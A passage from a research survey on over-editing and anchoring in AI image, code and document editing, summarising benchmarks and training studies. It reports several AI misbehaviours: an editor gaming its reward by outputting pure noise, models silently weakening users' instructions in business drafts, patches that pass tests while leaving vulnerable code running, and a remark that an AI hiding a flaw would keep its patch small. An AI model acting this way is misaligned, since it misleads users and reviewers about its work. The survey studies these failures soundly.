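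The editors changed more of the picture than necessary, especially when the edit was small. For edits that covered at least 6% of the picture, the typical changed area was one to eight times the required area, depending on the model. For edits that covered less than 0.1%, it was 50 to 1,400 times the required area. At the upper end, the model had changed nearly the whole picture. These figures exclude very slight color differences. When those are counted, Nano Banana 2 preserved only 13.6% of the pixels that should not have changed, and only 0.9% when the shapes had unusual colors.

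Most of the slight differences are harmless, but they make the edit harder to review. A code patch lists the changed lines, but a comparison of the two pictures would mark nearly every pixel as changed, so a reviewer couldn't use it to find a change that matters.

Tests on real pictures gave similar results. On satellite photographs, *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Google's models preserved roads, trees and nearby buildings relatively well when editing one place, whereas xAI's Grok often rebuilt the whole image. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) found that the Chinese model Qwen-Image-Edit altered a fox and a woman's appearance, though the instructions concerned neither. Restricting where the model edits reduced such changes without making it worse at following instructions.

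Training can also reduce unintended changes, though so far only slightly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, trained an editor with two rewards, one for carrying out the instruction and one for avoiding unintended changes. A second AI model compared each result with the source and listed the faults. On 600 edits, the average pixel difference outside the target area fell by 8.4%.

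The same study also tested rewarding only one of the two aims. An editor rewarded only for carrying out instructions changed too much and scored worse overall than before training. An editor rewarded only for avoiding unintended changes learned to produce pure noise, for which the second model listed no unintended changes. Returning the source untouched would have earned the same reward. Closeness to a draft is therefore a poor goal by itself, whether or not the draft is right.

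### Many small edits

Damage also accumulates when an editor redraws the whole picture each time. *MTEdit* (2026) reports on 5,000 pictures that each went through eight edits in a row. An automatic quality score started at around 4.3 for every method. By the eighth edit, it had fallen to 3.83 for GPT Image 2, 3.70 for Nano Banana 2 and 3.51 for Seedream 5.0 Lite. The score for a method designed to prevent this stayed at about 4.3 throughout.

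Checking each edit separately can miss the drift. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes editors that were meant to leave some areas unchanged. With each edit, those areas scored as more similar to the previous version, even as they moved further from the original. The suspected reason is that the picture takes on textures the model tends to produce, after which each redrawing changes it less. A reviewer should therefore compare the latest version with both the original and the previous version.

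### Dropping the source for a few steps

The best recent evidence for free generation comes from an experiment on image editing. An instruction-based editor can normally use the source image at every denoising step. In *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) removed the source for six of the 50 steps, gave the model a written description of the desired picture instead, and then restored the source. This improved edits on all three models tested. The share of edits carried out correctly rose from 73.4% to 76.5% on the smallest model and from 67.2% to 72.4% on another, BAGEL.

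Dropping the source for longer had a larger effect. When the smallest model ran without it from the sixth step onward, correct edits rose to 81.8%, and success at resizing objects rose from 21% to 38%. These gains suggest that the source had been preventing some correct edits, a form of anchoring. But similarity outside the target area fell from 0.81 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The six-step version reduced that similarity much less, from 0.81 to 0.78. An AI judge asked to look only for unrequested changes found almost no difference, at most 0.16 points out of 10 on any of the three models. Troeshestova and colleagues think the judge's scores are closer to what a viewer would notice, because the similarity measure drops sharply when a picture shifts only slightly. They haven't tested either measure against human judgments.

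### The one detail that matters

Measures of closeness can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving little weight to a serious error. Suppose an editor brightens a photograph of a receipt and changes one digit of the total. If the photograph has a million pixels and the digit covers 600 of them, the wrong digit adds at most 0.0006 to the average difference, while the harmless brightening adds far more. A low average therefore can't show that the total is still right.

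*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a real case in which an edit to the bottom-left panel of a four-panel comic also changed a girl's expression in the top-left panel. Such a change can alter the story. The paper recommends using a mask and copying the original pixels back everywhere outside it. Hu and colleagues say that unwanted changes to faces often concentrate in the features that carry a person's identity, though they give no measurements of this. If they are right, averaging the changes over the whole picture will understate the damage.

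A mask would protect the comic but not the receipt, because the digit is inside the area that the user asked to brighten. For the receipt, someone has to decide beforehand which details must not change, such as the digits of the total, and check each one directly.

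## Code and document experiments on changing only what is needed

Most picture edits have no single correct result, so it is hard to tell how much of an edit was necessary. With code, an experimenter can insert a bug into a working program, know exactly which change would undo it, and treat any other change a model makes as unnecessary.

### How much of a repair was necessary

Zhu and colleagues, whose study of over-editing was the source of the 60-line repair in the first section, built 400 such tasks by altering programs from a public set of Python problems, for example by changing `<` to `<=` or shifting a list index by one. They kept an altered program only if it failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines, and no repair needs to change more than two lines.

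Their measure counts tokens, which here are the names, numbers and symbols of Python code. Let $C$ be the corrupted program, $G$ the correct one and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d(X,Y)$ is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn $X$ into $Y$, divided by the length of the longer program. The excess edit distance is

$$E = d(M,C) - d(G,C).$$

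Suppose a function has 50 tokens and one of them is wrong. A model that changes 12 tokens moves 12/50 = 0.24 away from the corrupted program when 1/50 = 0.02 would have been enough, so its excess is 0.22. Zhu and colleagues calculated $E$ only for repairs that passed the tests, because otherwise a model could score well by leaving the program unchanged.

The study tested frontier models in 50 settings, some of which differed only in whether the same model used extended reasoning. When the prompt simply asked for a fix, the average excess ranged from 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.44 for GPT-5. The mean over all settings was 0.195, or roughly 21 unnecessary token changes in a function of typical length (about 110 tokens). Heavier rewriting didn't lead to more repairs. Opus 4.6 fixed 91% of the programs and GPT-5 fixed 71%. Every bug was small, though, so a model that rewrote the function took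 on a harder task than necessary.

The researchers then added to the request, "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The excess fell in all 50 settings, to a mean of 0.131, and the share of programs fixed rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Much over-editing is therefore a default that a user can change without reducing the share of programs fixed. Some over-editing remained, however. The instruction nearly halved GPT-5.5's excess, from 0.30 to 0.16, but that was still more than twice Claude Opus 4.7's excess without the instruction.

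More reasoning and larger models didn't reliably help. In one family of open models, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label what the extra edits did in 530 repairs that passed the tests and had an excess of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, about 63% solved the task again in a different way, and about 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one case, a function wrote processor measurements to a file with one record per line, and GPT-5.5's repair wrote them all as a single list. The tests passed, but another program that read the file line by line would have stopped working.

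### Which patches developers find easier to review

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether their measure matches what reviewers want. Three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, compared 100 pairs of patches without knowing which model had written each patch. Both patches in a pair repaired the same program and passed its tests. For each pair, the developers chose which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original.

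When a majority of the developers preferred one patch, it was the one with the lower excess in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. A measure of added branching and nesting matched their preference much less often, in 73% and 69% of cases. All three developers picked the same patch as easier to review in 77 of the 100 pairs.

This is good evidence about what developers prefer, although there were only three, all acquaintances of the researchers. It isn't evidence that developers catch more errors in small patches, because every patch had passed its tests and the developers were comparing patches, not looking for faults. A reviewer might even read a short patch less carefully because it looks easy.

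A large excess isn't always a fault either. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a large excess, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be reasonable alternative fixes, and was unsure about four.

### Passing the tests by rewriting

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures the same tendency in lines of code, with up to four planted bugs per program. It defines edit precision as the share of a model's changed lines that the repair needed, and bug recall as the share of bugs that the model fixed. If two changed lines would fix both bugs in a program and a model changes ten, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. (The benchmark allows up to two extra lines per bug if the model's own fix needs them.)

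The researchers told nine models to make minimal edits to 5,751 programs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the highest pass rate, 79.0%, with a precision of 45.0%. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, at 76.1% and 75.7%, but Codex's precision was 39.7% and Sonnet's was 71.8%. Comparing only their pass rates would miss this difference in how they repaired code.

These figures probably understate how well the models handle ordinary bugs, because the researchers removed the programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. But the gap between models also appeared on a second set of 484 programs, where a single bug could span up to 30 lines. GPT-5.5 passed the tests 84.3% of the time with a precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85.1% with a precision of 77.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 was as precise as Gemini but passed only 75.8%. A model can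 evidently be precise without passing fewer tests, though precision doesn't ensure that it passes more.

The instruction to make minimal edits mattered here too. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and Codex's fell below 20%. Letting models retry after a failure raised their pass rates but generally not their precision.

Over-editing also causes some failures. In 39% of the repairs that failed the tests despite including some correct edits, the model had fixed every planted bug but broken something else. A smaller patch would probably have worked in those cases.

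### Training models to leave code alone

A prompt has to be repeated every time, so several groups have tried to train models to change only what is needed. Zhu and colleagues first trained a small open 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the smallest possible repairs. It then fixed 93% of programs with the kinds of bugs it had trained on, but only 46% with new kinds. Its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

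Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model tried 16 repairs of each program. A repair that passed received a reward of $0.1 - E$, and one that failed received $-0.2$, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one. The trained model fixed 78% of programs with new kinds of bugs, with an average excess of 0.050, and its general coding score didn't fall. The same training with a reward for correctness alone fixed 73.5%, with an average excess of 0.189.

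The habit also carried over to real bugs in Java, a language not used in the training. The training reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's excess from 0.105 to 0.074 and barely changed its success rate, which went from 14.9% to 14.5%. Those success rates are too low for the model to be of much practical use.

Rewarding correctness alone can make over-editing worse. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way fixed more and more programs, but their edits also grew until the number of changed lines exceeded 60% of the faulty program's length. The paper's method adds a penalty for large edits, but only on programs the model already repairs often enough, so the model learns to fix a program before it learns to keep the fix small.

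The experiment used Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model fixed 57% of the programs, and in 37% of cases its fix was no larger than the reference repair. After training for correctness alone, it fixed 68% of the programs, but its fix was no larger than the reference in only 8% of cases. With the penalty, it fixed 69%, and its fix was no larger than the reference in 68% of cases, so the large rewrites had apparently not improved correctness.

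On Python programs, the penalty reduced the variety of the 3-billion-parameter model's attempts. Given ten attempts at each program, the model fixed 86% of the programs before training, 88% after training for correctness alone, but only 81% after training with the penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model lost less than one percentage point. The lost variety matters if good tests can pick out the one working repair among ten.

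*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without a reward. It lines up each faulty program with its corrected version and gives extra weight to the tokens that are the same in both, so the model learns to copy by default. Compared with ordinary training on corrected programs, this raised the first-attempt success rate by up to 65.6% in relative terms and made edits up to 32.6% smaller. The starting point was low, however. On real Java bugs, one model trained with PAFT fixed 10.1%, compared with 5.9% for an earlier method that also favors small changes. PAFT also changes the order of the training examples and how much of each one the model learns from, so the emphasis on copying explains only part of the gain.

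### Code by another author

A trusted draft often comes from someone other than the model that edits it, and this alone seems to make edits larger. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, had five models write their own versions of functions from real software projects. They kept the versions that passed the tests and asked every model to make the same change to each one. The four open models changed their own code less than other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to 14%. Seven of those differences were statistically significant. In one example, a model also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td` without being asked.

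Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model in the study, treated its own code and others' code much the same, so the effect may not apply to stronger models. Asking for the smallest possible edit did not reliably shrink the changes, although it helped in every setting that Zhu and colleagues tested. One reason may be that these tasks were real software changes, where it is less obvious which edits are necessary. Training with a reward for both passing tests and staying similar to the original halved the edits of the model that had edited the most.

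### Code that should have gone

Models also change too little, keeping code they should have removed. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan et al., 2026) studied patches that five models wrote for real bug reports. In 29.0% of the patches that passed the tests, the model added a condition to bypass code that the project's own developers removed.

Suppose a website still accepts an old master password, and a bug report describes one account that a stranger opened with it. Deleting the line that accepts the password protects every account. Adding a check that refuses the password for the reported account would pass a test based on the report but leave every other account vulnerable. The most common form of the pattern likewise adds a check for the reported case and leaves the old code running for all other inputs.

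Such a patch can look cautious because it deletes no existing lines. It is often larger than the developers' patch, but only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's patches of this kind were larger, so a reviewer who checked only size would have missed most of them.

Ordinary tests miss the problem too, since they rarely check that old code is gone. Ebrahimi and colleagues added such a check to 34 tasks and ran four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Success fell from 63.2% to 41.9%. Some patches that failed the check may still have been valid repairs, because the check requires the deletion the developers made.

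The researchers also built 200 tasks in which deletion is the only change needed. The best of 12 models, Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks even when told exactly which lines to remove, mostly because it deleted too much or added code, so finding the right lines is only part of the problem. Lack of practice may also contribute, since adding a small number of deletion examples to one 7-billion-parameter model's training reduced the problem and improved its results on ordinary bug reports.

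### Documents after 20 edits

Ledgers, recipes and contracts don't come with tests. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) therefore uses tasks that can be reversed. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into date order in a new session. If it does both steps perfectly, the result matches the original ledger.

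Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including subtitles and crystal structures, and has a separate scoring program for each. The recipe program treats 0.2 kg of butter as equal to 200 g but penalizes a change to 800 g. A full run consists of ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

All 19 models damaged the documents. The best three at the time were Gemini 3.1 Pro (with a final score of 80.9%), Claude Opus 4.6 (73.1%) and GPT-5.4 (71.5%). Their average loss was about 25%, compared with about 50% for all 19 models.

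If a document lost the same share of its remaining content at every step, a 25% loss over 20 interactions would mean a loss per interaction of

$$1 - 0.75^{1/20} \approx 0.014,$$

or about 1.4%. That suggests slow, even wear, which a user might notice in time. In fact, many round trips do almost no damage, and a few lose 10 to 30 points or more at once. Drops of at least 10 points account for between 81% and 86% of the three best models' total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had suffered at least one.

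Occasional checks are therefore unlikely to catch the damage. If Gemini's serious failures were equally likely in every round trip, each would have about a 5% chance of one. A user who checked a single round trip would usually find nothing seriously wrong and might conclude that the model was reliable. The leading models' errors are also harder to see, because these models mostly keep the content but get it wrong, while weaker models mostly lose it.

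In the main experiment, a model received the files as text and wrote out the changed files in full, so it could alter lines that had nothing to do with the task. The results show a risk in regenerating a document that one means to preserve, but they don't show that correcting a draft works better. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which made targeted edits possible. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by 3 points for GPT-5.4 and by 6 on average.

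That is weak evidence against targeted edits, though. The tools were basic, and GPT-5.4 used them to write files by hand slightly more often than it edited them with code. Most of the tasks also require reorganizing a document in depth, which a small patch can't do. Reorganizing the whole document was harder for the models than making local changes such as editing a piece of text.

The damage also depended heavily on the document's length and type. GPT-5.4's final score was 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of about 10,000. Python files were an exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving them almost perfectly.

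Newer models would probably do better. GPT-4o scored 14.7% on the same test, and only 16 months separate it from GPT-5.4. But later studies of other tasks find related problems. *DocOps* (2026) describes agents that make the requested change to an office document while breaking its formulas, styles or bookmarks.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 altered or weakened the user's instructions without saying so in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The average for the other 13 models was 5.8%. The study tested instruction following, so it doesn't show how well these models preserve an existing document. But earlier Claude models were among the most restrained editors in the studies of code, so a model's restraint with code may not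 reliably predict how it treats the terms of a contract.

### Why a small patch can still be dangerous

Half of the programs that Zhu and colleagues broke could be repaired by changing only one token. Changing one token had also been enough to break them, so a patch that introduced such a bug would be about as small as a patch can be.

Yang and colleagues describe a real bug in a Java program that reads a list of options. The program was supposed to skip any option that was switched off, but the code used `break` instead of `continue`, so the program also ignored every option after that one.

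Limiting the size of a correction restricts behavior less for code than for robots. A robot arm usually responds to a slightly different command with a slightly different movement, so a limit on the correction also limits what happens in that step. A small edit to a program can change its behavior greatly, so limiting the number of changed tokens doesn't limit the change in behavior.

A repair's size is better evidence of whether it makes unrequested changes. Zhu and colleagues extended their labeling to 8,195 repairs that passed the tests. Among those with no excess, only 1.6% changed the function's outputs or side effects in ways the repair didn't require. The share was 18% for an excess of up to 0.1, 29% for an excess between 0.1 and 0.3, and 36% for an excess of 0.5 or more. Most of the reduction in risk therefore comes from getting close to the smallest repair, and little comes from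 cutting a huge rewrite down to a moderate one. These percentages are rough, because models that labeled the same repairs agreed only moderately about this kind of change.

They also cover only repairs that passed the tests. The model trained to imitate the smallest repairs made the smallest successful edits of any method that Zhu and colleagues compared, but it failed on more than half of the programs with new kinds of bugs. A person or AI system trying to hide a flaw would also have good reason to make the patch small, because a reviewer is more likely to question 60 new lines than a `<` changed to `<=`. Someone still has to check every changed line, though a small patch makes that practical.

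### When a rewrite is right

Zhu and colleagues excluded new features and reorganizations of code, where large changes are intended. A rewrite is also appropriate when a program's whole approach is wrong, as was probably common among Jha's failed programs. If a program has collected several layers of special cases around code that nobody needs, a large patch that replaces them all may leave the next reviewer with less to read.

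Fixing only the reported bug can also leave others in place. In a sample from *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, 1.9% of the patches that passed the tests but seemed to change too much had fixed real bugs that were also in the reference solutions.

A developer who wants both a fix and a rewrite can ask for them separately. The reviewer can then approve the small fix first and test the rewrite by running the old and new programs on the same inputs. Documents have no equally simple test, but under AlShikh's similar standard for business drafts, a model should write what the user asked for and keep any changes it suggests clearly separate from the draft.

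## Experiments on language models given a flawed draft

When a program contains one planted bug, nearly all of it is worth keeping, but a model whose draft takes the wrong approach has to notice the problem and then think of a different approach. Several research groups have measured how well models do this by giving them flawed drafts and comparing the results with attempts from scratch at the same problems.

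### Solving a problem with a wrong solution in view

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on up to eight sets of problems. Four sets came from mathematics competitions, and the others covered science, general knowledge, reasoning about code and a number puzzle. Each model solved the problems with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. The researchers prompted the models to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it, and then write a complete solution. They use "contextual drag" to mean the tendency of a wrong attempt in the context to cause similar errors in new attempts.

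To make the drafts realistic, the researchers took them from the three open models that did best on each set. They kept only problems that those models had both solved and failed at least twice.

The size of the effect varied greatly. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, solved 51.9% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, when it started from scratch, but only 17.5% when it was shown one wrong draft. GPT-5 fell only from 87.5% to 81.7% on AIME 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.75% on AIME 2024 with or without a wrong draft. Most open models lost between 10 and 20 percentage points on mathematics and often more on other subjects. On the number puzzle, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong draft and to 25.5% with two.

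The competition sets were small after selection. AIME 2025 contributed 13 problems, which each model tried 16 times, so a single problem could account for GPT-5's whole loss. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more secure because the model lost at least 18 points on all eight sets.

Much of GPT-OSS-20B's drop on AIME 2024 came from the instruction to check the draft. Given the wrong draft without that instruction, the model solved 41.3% of the problems, so the draft alone lowered its score by about 11 points and the instruction lowered it by another 24. Nvidia's Nemotron-32B scored about 67% on the wrong draft with or without the instruction, compared with 83.8% from scratch. Asking for a careful check is therefore not a reliable safeguard, and it lowers some models' scores.

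The damage can also build up over several rounds. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy slowly declined, while taking the most common answer from several independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

### What the new solution inherits

In the number puzzle, called the Game of 24, researchers can measure how much of a draft's structure a new solution keeps. The player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 2, 4, 6 and 8, a wrong draft might be (8 + 4) × 2 − 6, which makes 18. A model that sees this draft might try (8 + 4) × 2 + 6, which makes 30. A correct solution, 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2), has a different structure.

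Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of nodes that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one into the other. In the example, the failed second try differs from the draft by only one relabeled node.

Cheng and colleagues found that models shown a wrong draft wrote solutions closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch were. The prompt allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but removing that permission made little difference. This similarity suggests that the models copied part of the draft's reasoning as well as its final answer. Similarity doesn't measure correctness, though, because a correct solution can happen to resemble a wrong draft.

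### Warning labels and other remedies

Telling models that a draft is wrong does not reliably restore their accuracy, which suggests that failing to notice errors is not the only problem. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to call the draft incorrect several times and to forbid copying its answer. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-20B still solved only 17.5% of the AIME 2024 problems. The larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 25.0%, down from 43.8% without the warning. Nemotron-32B improved from 67.5% to 76.9%, which was still below its score from scratch.

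The label did help on the general-knowledge questions, where Nemotron-32B scored 80.3% with the label and 67.2% from scratch. These questions are multiple-choice, so a label marking one answer as wrong leaves fewer to choose from, which probably explains much of the gain.

Some models also recovered when they identified the error themselves. Nemotron-32B solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 problems in runs where it correctly judged the draft to be wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B solved only 28.5% in such runs. A model is more likely to spot an error in a problem it understands, so Nemotron's gain may come partly from counting only its better runs.

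The most successful remedy during use was to filter the draft. The model first wrote a plan without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft steps that fitted the plan, and solved the problem using those steps. This brought GPT-OSS-20B back to 53.1% on AIME 2024. Filtering worked less well on code, where Qwen3-8B reached 51.8%, compared with 67.5% from scratch. It also takes three calls to the model instead of the one needed for a fresh attempt.

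The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples to abandon a draft after finding an error in it and to reuse a correct draft. On AIME 2024, the model's score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but its score with a correct draft fell from 73.1% to 50.6%. The training apparently taught the model to rely less on all drafts, including correct ones.

### Retrying with and without the failed attempt

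*Try Again, Don't Look Back* used a design borrowed from drug trials to test whether showing a model its failed program helps it write a better one. Three sizes of the same model had up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks, under four conditions. The blind resampling condition repeated the original request. The placebo condition added the failed program and a note that it was wrong. The feedback condition gave the failed program and its test results, and the reflection condition also asked the model to diagnose the failure before rewriting.

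| Share of tasks solved | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Feedback | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try. Test feedback seems to raise that by 12 points, but simply asking again raises it by 18. The test results had no measurable benefit over the placebo at any model size. At 7 billion parameters, blind resampling did not differ significantly from the other methods.

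Anchoring seems to be the cause. When the prompt included the model's failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% under blind resampling. Reflection reduced the copying somewhat but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as blind resampling. Adding solved programs from other tasks had no clear effect, so prompt length was not the problem.

Seeing a failed first attempt lowered scores less for models whose first attempts were better. A model that solved 20% of the tasks at first scored 13.8 points lower when it saw its failed program, while one that solved 71% scored 1.9 points lower. The paper's explanation is that a stronger model's failed programs are better starting points. The trend is very regular, but it is based on six test setups, two of which used the same model at different numerical precision.

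*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) found a much larger gap on 252 failed programs for a simulated robot arm that had to lift and stack cubes. With up to five retries, a 7-billion-parameter model recovered 21.4% of the failures by editing its failed program and 68.3% by blind resampling. The editing prompt also worded the request differently and included advice about the failure, so the failed program may not be the whole cause of the low score.

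Writing a new program with short advice, such as to grasp the object before lifting it, recovered 85.3%. Advice chosen for a different failure did just as well, at 86.1%, so the benefit probably came from general guidance about the task. A designer can therefore use a lesson from a failed draft without keeping the draft.

But advice can also pass on an error. One task required gripping a nut by its rim, but the standard advice was to grasp objects at the center, and recovery fell from 97.5% to 82.5%.

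### Debugging decay and fresh starts

Long debugging sessions usually become less productive. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured this for 18 models on 164 short Python problems. They describe the effectiveness of attempt $t$ as

$$E(t) = E_0\, e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $E_0$ is the effectiveness of the first attempt and $\lambda$ sets how fast it declines. Effectiveness halves every $\ln 2/\lambda$ attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, with $\lambda = 1.11$, that is about 0.6 attempts, and for Qwen2.5-Coder, with $\lambda = 0.46$, it is 1.5. The formula fitted most of the models well, though three of them poorly. Adnan and Kuhn report that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

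Returns would decline in this way even if every attempt started from scratch, because early attempts solve the easier problems and leave the harder ones for later attempts. The decline is therefore not in itself evidence of anchoring. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found that about half of the total gain came from the first two of eight retries, whatever the kind of retry.

Adnan and Kuhn's test of fresh starts is better evidence, because both methods faced the same problems with the same budget of six attempts. At a point calculated from each model's decay rate, the software cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. Final scores rose from 72.6% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.1% to 92.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a 16-billion-parameter model. The researchers tried two restart points on each of nine models. Restarting scored higher in 16 of the 18 comparisons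 and solved one fewer problem in each of the other two, but several of the gains were only a few problems.

### When seeing the draft helps

Repair does better with some larger models. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found that up to four rounds of repair improved all seven models tested over a single attempt, by 5 to 17 points on one set of Python problems and by 16 to 30 on another. Arimbur also gave four of the models five independent attempts at each problem in the first set. Llama 3.1 8B solved more problems with independent attempts (79.9%) than with repair (76.8%). Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3% compared with 90.9%), as did Llama 4 Scout (89.6% compared with 86.0%), and Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. Repair also used 39–54% fewer tokens than independent attempts on the three larger models.

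The comparison is imperfect because the repairs always used the model's most likely output, while the independent attempts involved random choices. The gap for Llama 3.3 70B is also only four problems. But the result fits the trend in the placebo study, where looking back did less harm as models improved.

Repair worked best when the error message pointed to the fault. The models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong output. A wrong approach usually produces the second kind of failure.

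In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models may fix more bugs from real Python projects when shown a record of their failed attempt. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 29.8% of 181 earlier failures when it retried without the record and 39.2% when it retried with it. The larger GPT-5.4 improved by about 11 points from 43.5%. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the plausible range for GPT-5.4-mini ran from no effect to a gain of 19 points.

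The record seems to have helped mainly by making the model more likely to attempt a repair. GPT-5.4-mini finished without changing any Python file in 31% of plain retries and 14% of retries with the record. When it edited the right file, it succeeded about as often with the record (46%) as without it (44%). Each retry also started from the original project, so the model could learn from its failed changes without having to build on them.

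The record's advantage for GPT-5.4-mini fell from 9.4 to 5.0 percentage points when repairs also had to pass other tests that the developers' own fix passes. Among the model's successful retries, 11 of 71 with the record failed these additional tests, compared with 3 of 54 plain retries. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen the failing tests may aim its repair at them.

The clearest gains from a draft come from diffusion language models, which start with masked or random text and improve it over several steps. These models can change any word at any step, but they ordinarily write one block at a time and leave each finished block alone. *Speculative Correction* (Chen, Wu and Kawaguchi, 2026) instead had such a model quickly draft the whole answer and then revise all of it together. Compared with the same model's ordinary method, this raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.9% on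 school mathematics problems and from 54.5% to 69.3% on Python tasks, and it was 1.2 times as fast on the mathematics.

Revision worked poorly when it began from fully masked text, so the draft itself was useful. But the revision stage was short, and a model normally needs more steps to generate text from scratch.

These drafts helped, perhaps mainly because nobody had selected them for being wrong, but revision also introduced some errors. When a smaller model wrote the drafts, the larger one corrected 111 wrong answers to the mathematics problems and made 19 right answers wrong. On the Python tasks, it corrected 324 wrong answers and made 66 right ones wrong.

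### Recent models with exact feedback

The newest models in these experiments can follow exact corrections almost perfectly. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that obeyed strict rules, such as containing an exact number of words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded in 17.4%.

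Skill at revising was partly separate from skill at drafting. When given the same Qwen3 14B drafts to revise, Llama 3.1 8B satisfied the rules 84.6% of the time, while Qwen3 14B did so only 15.8% of the time. When models failed, they often repeated an earlier draft word for word. Deleting the earlier conversation changed how often they stopped repeating drafts but did not reliably improve the final result.

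Four extra words are much easier to correct than a mistaken idea in a proof, and no program can list every flaw in such an idea. These scores are therefore good evidence that strong models can act on precise feedback, but weak evidence that they can abandon a wrong approach.

### The break-even point

Whether to show a model a draft depends largely on how often the draft is right. Let $s$ be the model's chance of success from scratch, $w$ its chance with a wrong draft and $r$ its chance with a right one. If the draft is right with probability $p$, a model that sees it succeeds with probability $pr + (1-p)w$. When $r$ is larger than $w$, this beats starting from scratch if

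$$p > \frac{s-w}{r-w}.$$

For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, $s$ is 0.519 and $w$ is 0.175. Cheng and colleagues measured $r$, the model's success rate when given a correct draft, at 0.731, which puts the break-even point at 0.344/0.556, or 62%. If $r$ were 0.95, the break-even point would be 44%. The same calculation with measured values gives 47% to 68% for the other three competition sets.

GPT-OSS-20B's own first attempts at these problems are right about 52% of the time, which is below the break-even point, so revising them should lower its score to about 46%. This estimate is rough because the drafts used to measure $r$ and $w$ came from other models, but it agrees with the decline the researchers saw when the model kept revising its own work.

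The break-even point depends on the prompt as well as the model. Without the instruction to check the draft, $w$ rises to 0.413. If right drafts still helped as much as before, the break-even point would fall to 33%. If $w$ is at least as high as $s$, even a draft that is certainly wrong is worth showing. This may be true of GPT-5.4-mini with its record of failed repairs.

Averages can mislead here, because hard questions produce more wrong drafts. Suppose that half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard, with these success rates:

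| | Drafts that are right | From scratch | With a wrong draft | With a right draft | With whatever draft it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 90% | 60% | 99% | 95% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 20% | 5% | 50% | 14% |

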